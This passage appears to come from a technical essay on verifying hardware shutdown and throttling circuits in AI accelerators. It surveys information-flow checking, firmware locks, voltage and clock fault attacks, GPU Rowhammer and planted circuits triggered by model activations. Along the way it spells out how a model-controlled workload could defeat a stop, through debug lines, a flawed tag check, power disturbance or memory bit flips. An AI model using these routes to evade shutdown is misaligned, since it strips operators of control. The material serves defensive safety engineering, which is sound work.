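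An alarm threshold or a rate limit needs the sixth policy. The configuration registers have fixed labels, which the compiler can check completely. The encryption pipeline holds data from several users at once, so its labels have to change while the chip runs. An 8-bit tag moves through the pipeline with each piece of data, and extra circuits check the tags. The compiler verifies that these run-time checks are present and that the tags match the data.

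The compiler found all the flaws that the team had identified in the unprotected design. One let a user delay another user's work by stalling the pipeline. Another, a missing length check, let a user overwrite someone else's key. The team changed about 70 lines of code to add the labels and checks and fix the flaws. On an FPGA, the protected design used 5.6% more lookup tables, 6.6% more flip-flops and 10% more memory blocks, and it still ran at 400 MHz. Unlike taint logic for simulation, the tags and checks are part of the finished chip.

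Fixed labels can be too strict for a circuit with a lock. In the stop circuit, `clear` is untrusted and `stop` is trusted, so the compiler would reject the line that computes `stop`, even though a closed lock makes it safe. ChiselFlow also allows labels that depend on another signal's value. A designer could perhaps treat `stop` as trusted only while the lock is closed, but would then have to deal with the value that `stop` already holds when the lock closes.

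The designer could also endorse the flow, which weakens the guarantee but leaves a visible exception. Jiang and colleagues point out that any remaining leak has to pass through one of these exceptions, which are much easier to review than the whole design. The labels also have to be right. If the host's driver is labeled as the supervisor, a model that controls the driver can change every configuration register without breaking the sixth policy.

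### From a small block to a whole chip

The largest circuit in the SecIC3 tests, the secure enclave, has about 600,000 gates per copy. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, or very roughly 20 billion gates at four transistors each, which is about 33,000 times as many. Much of a GPU is memory with a repeating structure, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in complexity, but these methods are still far from proving anything about a whole accelerator. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) similarly concludes that formal proof works well on small subsystems but is rarely enough by itself for a full chip.

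The safety circuits are much smaller. Ma and Forzani's cap on cache responses, described earlier, needs only 160 flip-flops to set the rate across the whole cache. Proving the absence of a flow in such a block on its own looks feasible, but the result depends on what the engineer assumes about the wires that cross the block's boundary.

Deutschmann and colleagues offer one way to leave out part of a design. If a block's inputs are equal in both copies, the checker may assume that its outputs are too. If the inputs can differ, the proof fails and the engineer has to examine the block. With this method and a few other reductions, they cut BOOM from more than 500,000 state bits in a single copy to about 47,000 in the two-copy version.

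The method would not help with an accelerator's compute units, because the model's data differ between the copies from the start. The proof has to let every wire from the compute units into the protected block take any value on any cycle. This makes the property harder to satisfy, but a successful proof holds whatever the compute units do, even if they contain design errors.

The engineer would have to establish several other facts about the boundary:

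- **Trusted inputs.** The proof gives both copies the same `trip` signal, so someone has to show that the model cannot influence `trip` outside the block. If the signal comes straight from a pin, tracing the wire may be enough on the chip itself. If it passes through a shared bus or a firmware processor, the proof has to cover those as well.
- **Clock and reset.** The two copies normally share these signals, so the proof will not reveal that a model can stop the clock or trigger a reset. The engineer has to trace the circuits that control them.
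- **Starting state.** The proof holds only if the locks are closed when the model gains control.
- **Outputs.** The stop signal has to reach the compute units. A gate outside the block could still cancel it.

Blocks that check a cryptographic message need one more exception. A model checker covers every possible input, including the correct tag on Forzani's trigger, so it would correctly show that the AI model can influence the shutdown circuit, even though a model without the key could almost never guess that tag. The engineer would have to endorse the signal that indicates a valid tag, verify the rest of the circuit with that signal as a trusted input, and rely on a separate cryptographic argument that the AI model cannot forge a message.

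## What a clean result does and does not certify

Suppose a tool finds no flow from the model-controlled signals to the protected ones. To conclude that the model cannot disable the shutdown circuit, an engineer also has to accept six premises:

1. The engineers labelled every model-controlled signal as a source.
2. They labelled every protected signal as a sink.
3. The check covered the whole design, including bought-in blocks and memories that the tool treats as closed boxes.
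4. Each endorsement is justified.
5. Firmware sets the locks as the check assumes.
6. The silicon matches the checked design, and the model has no physical way to influence the circuit.

If one of these premises is false, the circuit may still be safe, but the clean result no longer shows that it is. If each premise had an independent 95% chance of being true, the probability that all six are true would be $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$. Premise 6 depends on the finished chip, but engineers can test the other five against the design and its firmware.

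### How engineers checked OpenTitan's key memory

OpenTitan includes a controller for one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which stores keys and settings in bits that can be written only once. In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Meza, Restuccia and colleagues (2023) checked this controller with Radix, a commercial line of flow-tracking products. Radix-S, the tool used to test the stalled bus described earlier, belongs to the same line.

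They wanted to know whether the controller leaks a constant named `RndCnstKey`. This constant is fixed in the chip's wiring, and the controller uses it to encrypt other keys before storing them. Rizzo and Oberg, in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, explain how the team turned the question into a rule. They named an asset, an objective and a boundary that the asset's information must not cross. The same method works for a shutdown circuit:

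| | OpenTitan's key | An alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | `RndCnstKey` | The register that holds the threshold |
| Objective | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| Boundary | The controller's outputs | The edge of the safety circuit |
| Forbidden flow | From the key to the outputs | From signals outside the edge to the threshold |

Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, give the notation for both kinds of rule. The symbol `=/=>` means "must not flow to", and the signal names here are simplified:

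```
assert iflow (RndCnstKey      =/=> otp_outputs);
assert iflow (outside_signals =/=> alarm_threshold);
```

The team simulated the design with tracking logic, found key information in an unexpected place, traced the cause in the RTL and proposed a repair. The fault was in the scrambler, the block that does the encryption. A scrambler works in rounds, each of which mixes the data further with the key. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, has a simplified ten-round version in MITRE's *CWE-1431*. The fault and the repair come down to one line:

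```
assign data_o = data_state;               // before
assign data_o = valid ? data_state : 0;   // after
```

`data_state` holds the running result, and `valid` is 1 only after the tenth round. Before the repair, the output also carried the results of the first nine rounds, which might help an attacker work out the key. Both versions would have passed a functional test that read the output only when `valid` was 1.

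Meza submitted the repair to OpenTitan in June 2022, and the project accepted it (*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, 2024). MITRE's catalogue had no entry for this kind of weakness, so Meza and Oberg contributed one, which MITRE published in April 2025 (UC San Diego, *Putting a Name to a Face*, 2025).

Rizzo and Oberg rated the risk low because other logic kept the intermediate values from leaving the controller. Neither is neutral, since Oberg works for Cycuity, which sells Radix, and Rizzo works for OpenTitan. The method found a design flaw, but apparently not one that an attacker could have exploited. It also tested secrecy, while a shutdown circuit mainly needs integrity.

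The check also did not produce a clean result. Meza and Kastner tracked the same key through one of OpenTitan's short standard tests and found that its information reached 11 of the controller's 19 outputs. Many of these flows are unavoidable, since anything the controller encrypts or decrypts with the key depends on it. A taint bit records that dependence but not whether someone could recover the key. Rizzo and Oberg conclude that the key never leaves the controller unscrambled, based on both the tool and engineers' analysis of the flows.

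### Sources that nobody labelled

A forgotten source can make a dangerous circuit look safe. Here is the earlier shutdown circuit with a second way to cancel an alarm, which engineers added for debugging:

```
assign c    = (clear & ~lock) | dbg_clear;
assign halt = ext_halt | (alarm & ~c);
```

Suppose the lock is closed and the engineer has labelled only `clear` as a source. The lock blocks `clear`, so `halt` never becomes tainted and the tool reports no flow. But anyone who can set `dbg_clear` to 1 can still cancel the alarm.

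Debug and test signals are easy to forget because they do nothing in normal operation. OpenTitan's interface list for the OTP controller includes control inputs for observing the chip's analogue circuits and an eight-bit bus that outputs the observations. Whether a debug port is open can also depend on stored data, so a port that is harmless in one state of the chip may be a source in another. *Pentimento* (2023), a paper on data that remains in rented FPGAs, notes that values in OpenTitan's OTP memory influence test functions, debugging and "backdoor" access to memory.

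Design tools can also add test circuits after the RTL check. Chip designers commonly connect registers into scan chains, long shift registers that let factory equipment load and read every bit. These are usually inserted during or after synthesis. A scan chain that runs through a lock bit can set it to any value, so engineers have to repeat the check on the netlist or prove that nothing the model controls can switch on test mode.

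Firmware processors are harder to check because the RTL contains the processor and its memory, but usually not the firmware. A simulation therefore covers only the firmware version that the test loads. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the GSP's firmware comes with the driver. If a later version added a command that wrote to a limit register, the earlier result would be out of date even though the hardware had not changed.

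The best remedy is to treat every signal outside the safety circuit as a source unless the engineer lists it as trusted, as the second rule above does. `dbg_clear` would then be a source automatically, and the tool would report it in any test that raised an alarm without an operator's stop. If the engineer forgot to list a trusted signal, the tool would report a false positive, which would take time to check but wouldn't hide a real problem.

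For firmware, the same policy means letting the control processor send any command to any address it can reach. The tool will then report a flow to every protected register the processor can write. The designer has to either block those writes in hardware or accept the firmware as part of the trusted system and verify it too.

### Protected signals beyond the stop wire

An engineer can label the right sources and still put the sink in the wrong place. Suppose `run` enables the compute units:

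```
assign run = ~halt | force_run;
```

If `halt` is the only sink, the check can pass even when a model that controls `force_run` can keep the chip running after `halt` is asserted. The check therefore has to extend to the last gate before the compute units. Plain noninterference is too strict there, because a compute unit may legitimately switch itself off when its work is done. The one-sided requirement fits better, since it requires only that `run` must go to 0 when `halt` is asserted.

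Real chips have many signals to protect. *Pentimento* identifies twenty security-critical assets in OpenTitan, including keys, stored state values and signals that carry sensitive data. The check of `RndCnstKey` covers one key. *AKER* (2021), a framework for access control on chips, expanded 18 property templates into 316 properties, 164 for information flow and 152 ordinary trace properties. Templates reduce the amount of writing, but they generate no properties for an asset that nobody listed.

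*Automating Hardware Security Property Generation* (Kastner, Restuccia and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with Intel engineers, addresses the work of writing properties. People still have to choose the assets, and Meza and colleagues describe their method as turning human knowledge of assets into formal properties. Engineers can consult MITRE's lists of known weaknesses for problems they might have overlooked. One such list, *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses List*, combines data analysis with the judgement of hardware specialists.

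For a shutdown circuit, software can also trace the RTL backwards from `run` and list every register that might affect it. The engineer then marks each one as protected or writes down why it doesn't need protection. This is practical only if the safety circuit is small and has few connections to the rest of the chip. Meza and Kastner counted 11,579 registers and other signals in OpenTitan's OTP controller alone, with 32,084 possible direct flows between them. About 15% of these flows run through a condition, such as an `if` statement, so a reviewer who looked only for copied values would miss them.

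### Closed blocks and untested behaviour

Chip designers buy many blocks from other companies, sometimes without readable RTL. A tool can treat such a block as a closed box, but it then needs a rule for whether the block's outputs are tainted. If it assumes they never are, it loses track of any influence that passes through the block.

Memory can cause the same problem. A tool that did not analyze the inside of main memory and assumed its outputs were untainted would miss the workload's path to the ShadowScope+ monitor's reference values.

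OpenTitan's OTP controller is open source, but the memory it controls is not. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* describes a proprietary block that connects the controller to the storage and handles both normal and debug accesses. In the version of the design that Google hosts for its OpenSecura project, simulations use a generic model in place of that block. According to that version's documentation, the controller copies some of the memory's contents into registers at power-up and supplies them to the rest of the chip, so the security of both the controller and the memory matters.

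Meza and Kastner found no path from the key to six of the 19 outputs. The names of these six suggest that most are test, observation and power-sequencing ports, the kind that a proprietary memory block would drive. If the generic model left them unconnected, the result applies only to that model and not to the block in the manufactured chip. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

A safer rule is to assume that the model controls every output of a closed box. The result then holds whatever the box does, but it may include many false positives. Alternatively, the vendor could run the check on the full RTL and share the result, but the buyer would have to trust the vendor's labels, which is weaker than inspecting them.

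A simulation can also include every block and still miss behaviour. The same OTP test shows this clearly:

| Share of the simulation completed | Outputs that key information had reached |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 100% | 11 |

If the team had stopped the test a quarter of the way through, all 19 outputs would have looked clean. Information from the key reached the eleventh output, on one of the controller's bus interfaces, only in the last quarter. Two interrupt outputs also have a path from the key, but the test never activated it, and the nearest signal carrying information from the key was still 26 steps away. Meza and Kastner propose reporting such distances, along with the share of possible paths that a test activated, so that readers can tell whether a clean result came from a thorough test or from one that exercised little of the design.

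Security competitions also show what checks miss. In Hack@DAC, teams search a chip design for flaws that the organisers have planted. In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) combined the results of the 2018 contest, which had 54 teams, with their own tests of verification methods. They concluded that even combinations of methods would miss serious flaws, partly because chips contain many blocks with complicated dependencies. They also wrote a software attack that exploited one of the undetected flaws.

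Those results are older than the taint-tracking and proof tools described in the previous two sections, several of which can find timing flows that older methods often missed. But as recently as 2023, the Ibex developers' checks missed the timing flaw described earlier. Planted flaws are also only a rough guide to what remains in a real chip, because they are limited to the kinds of flaws the organisers thought of.

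### Exceptions that hide a flaw

An endorsement tells the tool to ignore a flow, and it may hide more than the engineer intended. Kastner, in *Moving Hardware from “Security through Obscurity” to “Secure by Design”*, shows how to write one. A key may leave a chip only after passing through the encryption block, here called `aes`:

```
assert iflow (key =/=> $all_outputs ignoring aes.$all_outputs);
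```

The tool stops following the key at any output of the encryption block. Passing this rule shows that the key takes no other route, which is useful in a large design, but the rule doesn't check whether what leaves the block is safe.

OpenTitan's scrambler shows why the assumption that an encryption block's outputs are safe to ignore needs its own check. The scrambler's encryption block released intermediate values through its normal output, so a rule that ignored all the scrambler's outputs would have passed the faulty design. The team found the flaw because it checked information flow inside the controller as well as at its boundary.

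A shutdown circuit could have a similar flaw. Suppose it accepts an authenticated trigger like Forzani's, and the engineer endorses `tag_ok`, the signal that a message has a valid tag. The circuit compares the tag one byte at a time. A bit named `match` starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the first wrong byte:

```
assign tag_ok = match;           // faulty
assign tag_ok = done && match;   // repaired
```

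In the faulty version, `tag_ok` is 1 before the circuit has compared any bytes, so any message could briefly pass as genuine. If a genuine message can release a stop, the model could restart the chip without the key. The flow check would not reveal this, because the engineer configured it to treat `tag_ok` as trusted.

The exception should therefore apply only to the exact signal and the exact moment at which influence is legitimate. Here that means endorsing `match` only when `done` is 1, and treating it as model-controlled at all other times. The faulty version would then fail the check. A separate assertion can confirm that `done` never becomes 1 before the comparison has finished:

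```
assert property (@(posedge clk) done |-> bytes_compared == 16);
```

Some exceptions have no such precise test. For example, an engineer who endorses a temperature reading has to justify doing so with measurements. Each exception needs a written reason and a review by someone who didn't write it, and it should be reviewed again whenever the block behind it changes.

### Locks that the start-up code leaves open

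Proofs about locked settings usually assume that trusted code has already set the lock. Even if the hardware check is correct, the chip can still be exposed if a start-up program skips a step or runs in the wrong order.

The OTP memory's write protection depends on a manufacturing step. According to the documentation that Google hosts, the maker blocks further writes to a section of the memory by computing a digest, a short value derived from the section's contents, and storing it there. In OpenTitan's guide for programmers, production software is expected only to read the memory, because write access "has been locked down" during manufacture. If the factory never stored the digest for one section, the RTL would be exactly as verified, but software could still write to any bits there that the maker had left unprogrammed.

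A simulation is unlikely to reveal this if every test begins with the correct start-up code. Engineers can verify the code with a method like the base case and step case described earlier, but they have to repeat the verification for each firmware version. They can also read back the lock bits on every chip before it leaves the factory. A later check over the network is less reliable, since a model that controls the host could forge the answer unless the chip signs it.

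A change to the hardware would make the premise less important:

```
assign halt = ~locked | stop_request;
```

The compute units now cannot run until the lock is closed. If the start-up code does not close the lock, the chip stays stopped and someone notices the fault. This applies the earlier fail-safe default to configuration. As long as only a reset can return `locked` to 0, the same line also stops the workload whenever a reset reopens the lock.

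The lock might still preserve a bad value, such as an alarm threshold of a million. A fixed upper limit in the wiring would prevent the worst cases. If the largest safe threshold is 1,000, for instance, the circuit can use the smaller of the register's value and 1,000:

$$\theta = \min(\theta_{\text{register}}, 1000).$$

Firmware could then make the monitor stricter but never more permissive than the wiring allows. However, nobody could raise the limit after manufacture, even if it caused too many false alarms.

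### Published checks and certification

Nobody appears to have published an information-flow check of a shutdown or throttling circuit in an AI accelerator. The closest published checks cover other hardware, such as OpenTitan's memory controller, Jiang and colleagues' encryption accelerator and the processor cores in the proof experiments. Chip companies may run such checks privately, but outsiders cannot evaluate the labels, exceptions or test coverage used in them.

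No standard or certification scheme appears to accept a clean flow check as sufficient evidence that a circuit is isolated. MITRE recommends flow tracking for finding the scrambler weakness and rates both simulation and formal verification as highly effective for it, while acknowledging the limits of each method in the same entry. But MITRE's catalogue is a reference work and does not certify products.

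lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* describes tools that test designs against physical attacks before manufacture. The research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommend this practice. The tools check for the effects of deliberate faults and for secrets that leak through physical measurements. They do not check whether a workload can reach a shutdown circuit.

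Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has levels that require formal methods, but cost is one obstacle to reaching them. Kastner estimates that an operating system designed for the demanding level EAL 6+ costs $10,000 per line of code, compared with $30 to $40 for a version of Linux at EAL 4+. If the higher rate applied to hardware, a 500-line shutdown circuit would cost $5 million, which a large GPU maker could afford. Kastner also remarks that these evaluations examine the development process more than the finished product.

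A certificate for a shutdown circuit would need to cover more than the tool's result, and an evaluator would want the list of trusted signals, the rules for closed blocks, the reason for each exception, and the firmware versions the result applies to. A second team could then rerun the check and look for flaws in its assumptions, for example by adding a path like `dbg_clear` to see whether the tool reports it.

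The evaluator would also need to test finished chips. Fraunhofer AISEC examined OpenTitan's engineering and production silicon under strong attack models, and the findings led to several hardening measures, according to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

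## Influence through power, heat and altered silicon

The last of the six premises in the previous section is that the model has no physical way to influence the safety circuit and that the manufactured chip matches the design engineers checked. Either part can be false even if the chip's RTL passed every information-flow check.

### What RTL leaves out

RTL specifies how a register's next value depends on other signals, but not how long the gates take to compute that value. On a 1 GHz chip, clock ticks are 1,000 picoseconds apart. Transistors switch more slowly when their supply voltage falls. If the gates that compute `halt` normally need 900 picoseconds, a voltage dip that slowed them by 15% would raise the time to 1,035 picoseconds, and the register could store a wrong value. Taint tracking would not detect this, because `halt` would still depend on the same signals, none of which is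 tainted.

The workload can cause a dip if the compute units and the safety circuit share a power supply. The voltage that reaches a circuit is roughly

$$V = V_0 - R\,I - L\,\frac{dI}{dt},$$

where $V_0$ is the regulator's output, $I$ is the current that the chip draws, and $R$ and $L$ are the resistance and inductance of the shared path. With $R = 0.05$ milliohms, a rise from 200 to 800 amperes lowers the voltage by 30 millivolts (values chosen for illustration). The last term adds a brief further drop when the current rises suddenly. A model influences $I$ through the work it gives the chip, and neither $V$ nor $I$ appears anywhere in the RTL.

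Chipmakers allow a voltage margin so that ordinary dips do no harm, but the margin increases energy use. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues explain in *Plundervolt* that a circuit's switching power is proportional to $fV^2$, where $f$ is the clock frequency and $V$ is the supply voltage. At a fixed frequency, raising the voltage by 5% therefore raises switching power by about 10%. They add that margins have shrunk as chipmakers have lowered supply voltages.

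A shared clock creates a similar problem, because a faster clock gives the gates less time to switch. The compute units also heat the silicon around them, which changes the speed of nearby transistors and can shift a sensor's readings.

Coupling also occurs in memory. DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and activity in one row of cells can drain charge from neighboring rows. In RTL, by contrast, the line `mem[addr] <= data` changes only one entry.

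### Faults from voltage and frequency controls

*CLKSCREW* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) showed that software could break a chip's security through its energy-management controls, without physical access to the device. On Android devices with Arm processors, a hostile driver could extract secret keys from TrustZone, the processor's protected area for sensitive code, and make it load code that the attacker had signed.

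The second result is more worrying for shutdown circuits, because Petrie's licences and signed firmware both depend on a signature check. Even a correctly designed check can accept the wrong code if the chip is running outside its proper operating range.

Murdock and colleagues attacked SGX, an Intel technology that protects a program even from the computer's operating system. They found that administrator-level software could lower the processor's voltage through an undocumented interface and cause errors in protected computations. They recovered cryptographic keys from the wrong results. SGX encrypts and authenticates data in main memory, but this did not stop the attack because the errors occurred inside the processor before the results reached memory.

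All the cores on the tested chips shared one voltage supply, so a voltage change made from one core affected all the others. A designer who gives a monitor its own cores, as in the Guillotine sandbox, would therefore need to give those cores their own supply.

The team caused errors in multiplications and the processor's AES encryption instructions, but could not cause any in additions, subtractions or simple logical operations. They suggest that multipliers fail first because signals pass through longer chains of gates. This is mildly reassuring for a shutdown circuit made of counters, comparisons and lock bits, but a signature checker is a greater concern because many signature methods rely heavily on multiplication.

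Both attacks needed privileged software, which an agent with administrator rights on the host would have. But neither study tested an AI accelerator or a shutdown circuit. Both used explicit voltage or frequency controls, so they don't show that a workload could cause the same errors just by drawing current. That inference is less certain because chipmakers design their margins for changing loads.

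Intel responded by disabling the voltage interface and letting remote parties check that it was off. Murdock and colleagues warned that this might not remove the root cause, because other power or clock features could allow similar faults. A person with access to the circuit board can still change the voltage.

The protected list for a safety circuit should include the registers that request its voltage and clock speed. An RTL check can then trace whether software influences those requests. On the Intel chips, the voltage request left the processor over a serial link to a regulator on the main board, so such a check would end at the chip's pins. Checking that the regulator supplies the right voltage requires measurement.

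### Memory disturbance on GPUs

Researchers have known for more than a decade that repeated access to one row of DRAM can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The evidence on GPUs is much newer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports 8 flipped bits in four memory banks (sections) of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card after 30 hours of testing per bank. An A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 showed none.

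Three more attacks followed in spring 2026. One of them, GeForge, flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Another gave the attacker full control of the host computer even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a GPU can reach, was switched on.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. The attacker starts as an ordinary user who may only run compute kernels and ends with administrator rights on the host. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model lacks those rights just because nobody granted them.

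NVIDIA's main recommended defence had been error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data. Lin and colleagues counted how many flips fell in the same 16-byte word, the unit that the correction is thought to protect. They did this on four banks of each card with correction switched off:

| Flips in one word | What error correction would do | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the bit | About 188,000 |
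| 2 | Detect the error but not correct it | 387 |
| 3 | Possibly change the wrong bit, without warning | 2 |

With error correction switched on, they caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. This is the kind of stop described earlier, one that nobody ordered, and it is a nuisance. Silent errors are more dangerous, and the team used one to gain administrator rights on the host.

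They also gained those rights through an error that the GPU detected, on a host with its IOMMU off. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, and the final steps of the attack took less than 1 millisecond. At 1 GHz, 10 milliseconds is 10 million cycles, which is far too large an $N$ for a safety response.

All the successful attacks in this study were on older workstation cards. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with newer GDDR6 memory, GDDR6X or HBM, the stacked memory common in data-centre accelerators. They suggest that built-in defences may explain the difference. But a low count is weak evidence of safety, because four banks of an A6000 gave 8 flips in the 2025 tests and more than 57,000 in 2026, after the researchers improved their method.

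None of these studies attacked a shutdown circuit. The `stop` register and its lock bit would normally be flip-flops, which actively hold their values, whereas DRAM cells leak charge. A safety system is exposed through the data it keeps in main memory, such as the reference values of the ShadowScope+ monitor. A designer can move those values onto the chip or have the circuit authenticate them on every read. SGX already authenticated its protected memory this way, and a flipped bit there halted the whole system, which is a fail-safe response.

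An August notice from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, relays NVIDIA's current guidance that operators should combine error correction with an active IOMMU, monitor memory errors and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. Neither error correction nor a driver update is a complete fix. According to Lin and colleagues, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can slow programs by up to 10%. They also warn that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an administrator could underestimate an attack.

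### Building physical separation

The international standard IEC 61508, used for safety systems in factories and machinery, sets rules for putting redundant circuits on one chip in Annex E of Part 2. It requires a separate physical block for each redundant channel and each monitoring element, such as a watchdog. Each channel needs its own inputs and outputs, which may not run through another block. The blocks must be far enough apart to prevent short circuits and crosstalk (interference between neighbouring wires). The designer must also deal with power-supply faults and with temperature rises that could affect several blocks.

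The standard then asks for an estimate of $\beta$, the share of failures that would affect both channels at once. The estimate starts at 33%, goes up or down with specific features of the design, and may not end above 25%. If each channel fails with probability $p$ when someone needs it, the probability that both fail is roughly

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and fully independent channels, the probability that both fail is $10^{-12}$. With $\beta = 25\%$, it is about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the second channel reduces the risk by a factor of only four. This estimate covers only accidental failures. A model that looked for conditions that disturb both channels could make joint failures much more common, so removing shared causes is better than relying on the estimate.

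The most direct way to remove them is to give the safety circuit its own power pins, voltage regulator and clock source, with settings that software cannot change. This takes extra pins and board space. Signals that cross between the two clocks also need synchronising circuits, which usually add a few cycles of delay, a negligible amount if the deadline for a stop is a microsecond. However, a separate supply can fail on its own, and a circuit without power cannot send a stop command, so the compute units should be wired to stop if the line from the safety circuit goes dead.

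Sensors can measure the voltage, clock and temperature and stop the chip when a reading leaves a fixed range. They must be fast, because voltage can change quickly. Murdock and colleagues cite a regulator that can change its output by up to 80 millivolts per microsecond. At that rate, if a safety circuit tolerated a drop of 40 millivolts (an illustrative value), the sensor would have half a microsecond to respond, or 500 cycles at 1 GHz. A sudden change in load could cause an even faster dip. Tight limits would catch more of these events but also stop the chip by accident more often. If firmware can change the limits, those limits need the same protection as an alarm threshold.

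Placing circuits farther apart on the chip reduces heating and crosstalk but requires longer wires, and it does little about interference through a shared power supply. Distance can't help Petrie's thousands of security blocks much, because each sits beside the logic it controls. If these identical blocks share one supply, they could all fail together.

Duplicating a circuit as small as Forzani's adds little area, since two copies would take up less than two millionths of a GPU. The chip should run only while both copies enable it. Some automotive processors run the second copy a few cycles behind the first, so that a brief disturbance reaches the two at different points in the computation. For protected programs, Murdock and colleagues propose running each computation twice and halting if the results differ, which adds much more overhead than duplicating a small circuit.

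A final option is a cut-off outside the accelerator. A small controller on the board, with its own power supply, could switch off the accelerator's regulator if the safety circuit stopped sending a regular signal. The controller would not depend on the accelerator's temperature or voltage. It must not accept commands from the host, and it needs a direct stop line from the operator because a fault could block a stop while leaving the safety circuit's signal running. Cutting the power also loses any unsaved work. Apart from duplication, none of these measures appears to have published cost figures for an AI accelerator.

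### Changes on the way to silicon

Synthesis tools can undo some of this protection without breaking any logical rule. Suppose a designer duplicates a safety circuit and combines the two results:

```
assign run = run_a & run_b;
```

If the copies are identical and receive the same inputs, `run_a` always equals `run_b` in the RTL. A tool that removes redundant logic may therefore keep one copy and connect it directly to `run`. This removes the protection against physical faults without changing the result of any flow check. The designer has to tell the tool to keep both copies and then confirm that both are in the netlist.

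Recovery logic has the same weakness. A designer might add a rule that returns the circuit to "stopped" from any invalid state. The tool may delete this rule as unnecessary if no sequence of inputs leads to an invalid state, even though a voltage fault can put a register into one.

After synthesis, other tools add circuits, including the scan chains described earlier. These additions are legitimate and documented, so engineers can include them in a later check. Someone who adds a circuit maliciously would leave it out of the files that engineers check.

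### A planted circuit that responds to a model

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack that combines an altered model with a malicious circuit. The attack alters at most three neurons in an image classifier so that they respond strongly to a chosen pattern. A small hidden circuit in the accelerator detects this response and changes the classifier's answer.

Without the hidden circuit, the altered model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer on at most 0.6% of images with the pattern. With the circuit, the rate was 93% to 100%. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than three percentage points. Two tools that search models for tampering never flagged the altered ones, and the attack survived the retraining methods the team tried.

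Activations are signals the model controls, and here they reached logic that was not in the checked design. This suggests that a planted circuit could connect them to `halt` instead, and a model that produced the right values could then prevent a stop. Amgain and colleagues did not test this. A person would have to plant the circuit, and the model would have to produce the triggering values, either by chance or because someone had altered it to do so. Even crude taint rules could detect the path from the activations to `halt` if the circuit were in the RTL. They miss it here only because the engineer runs them on a file that doesn't contain the circuit.

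The team estimated the added area, at most 0.1%, by synthesising the design for an old 45-nanometre process, and did not report manufacturing a chip. They studied custom accelerators for small devices and excluded GPUs. Their experiments showed that the circuit evades model-level defences, but they did not test whether it could be found on a real chip. They argue that hardware tests would be impractical because the trigger is rare and the circuit is too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation.

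Swarup Bhunia, one of the team, was more optimistic about detection in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. He said an effective defence could combine checks on the manufactured silicon with monitoring while the model runs. He also expects the method to work on accelerators for language models, which the group is now studying.

### Examining the finished chip

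Engineers can run the easiest checks before manufacture. An equivalence checker can prove that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL, and engineers can repeat the information-flow check on the netlist after the other tools have added their circuits. This repeated check is much slower than the RTL check, but it covers test circuits and synthesis mistakes. It cannot detect changes that a factory makes later. Equivalence checking also misses the merged copies described above, because the merged circuit computes the same function.

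Ordinary factory tests are unlikely to trigger a well-hidden circuit. If it responds to only one 64-bit value, random testing needs about $2^{63}$ attempts on average, or 292 years at a billion attempts per second.

Imaging avoids the need to guess the trigger. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one by one, photographs them with an electron microscope and compares the result with the intended layout. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample. If a fraction $q$ of the chips contains an altered circuit, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is

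$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If the factory altered every chip, any sample will include an altered one. If it altered 1% of them, 50 samples give a 39% chance of including an altered chip, and a 95% chance requires about 300. The laboratory must still recognise the alteration, and changes that affect only the chemical doping of the transistors can be hard to see in ordinary images. A malicious circuit that was already in the layout would match the reference, so imaging would not reveal it. Imaging therefore works best for a small safety circuit after engineers have compared its layout with the checked RTL.

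A laboratory can also stress working chips by varying the voltage, clock and temperature and running workloads that draw current in sudden bursts, requesting a stop each time. Of these methods, only this one directly tests physical coupling. If a chip stops on all $n$ independent requests, the failure rate under those conditions is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A million requests at one per millisecond would take 17 minutes and give a bound of three in a million.

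The bound applies only to the chips, workloads and conditions in the test. A model that writes its own compute kernels could find a workload the laboratory never tried, and chips may behave differently after years of use. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem for controls built into AI chips. For a shutdown circuit, the laboratory should test the heaviest and most abrupt loads it can create, and repeat the tests on chips that have aged in service.
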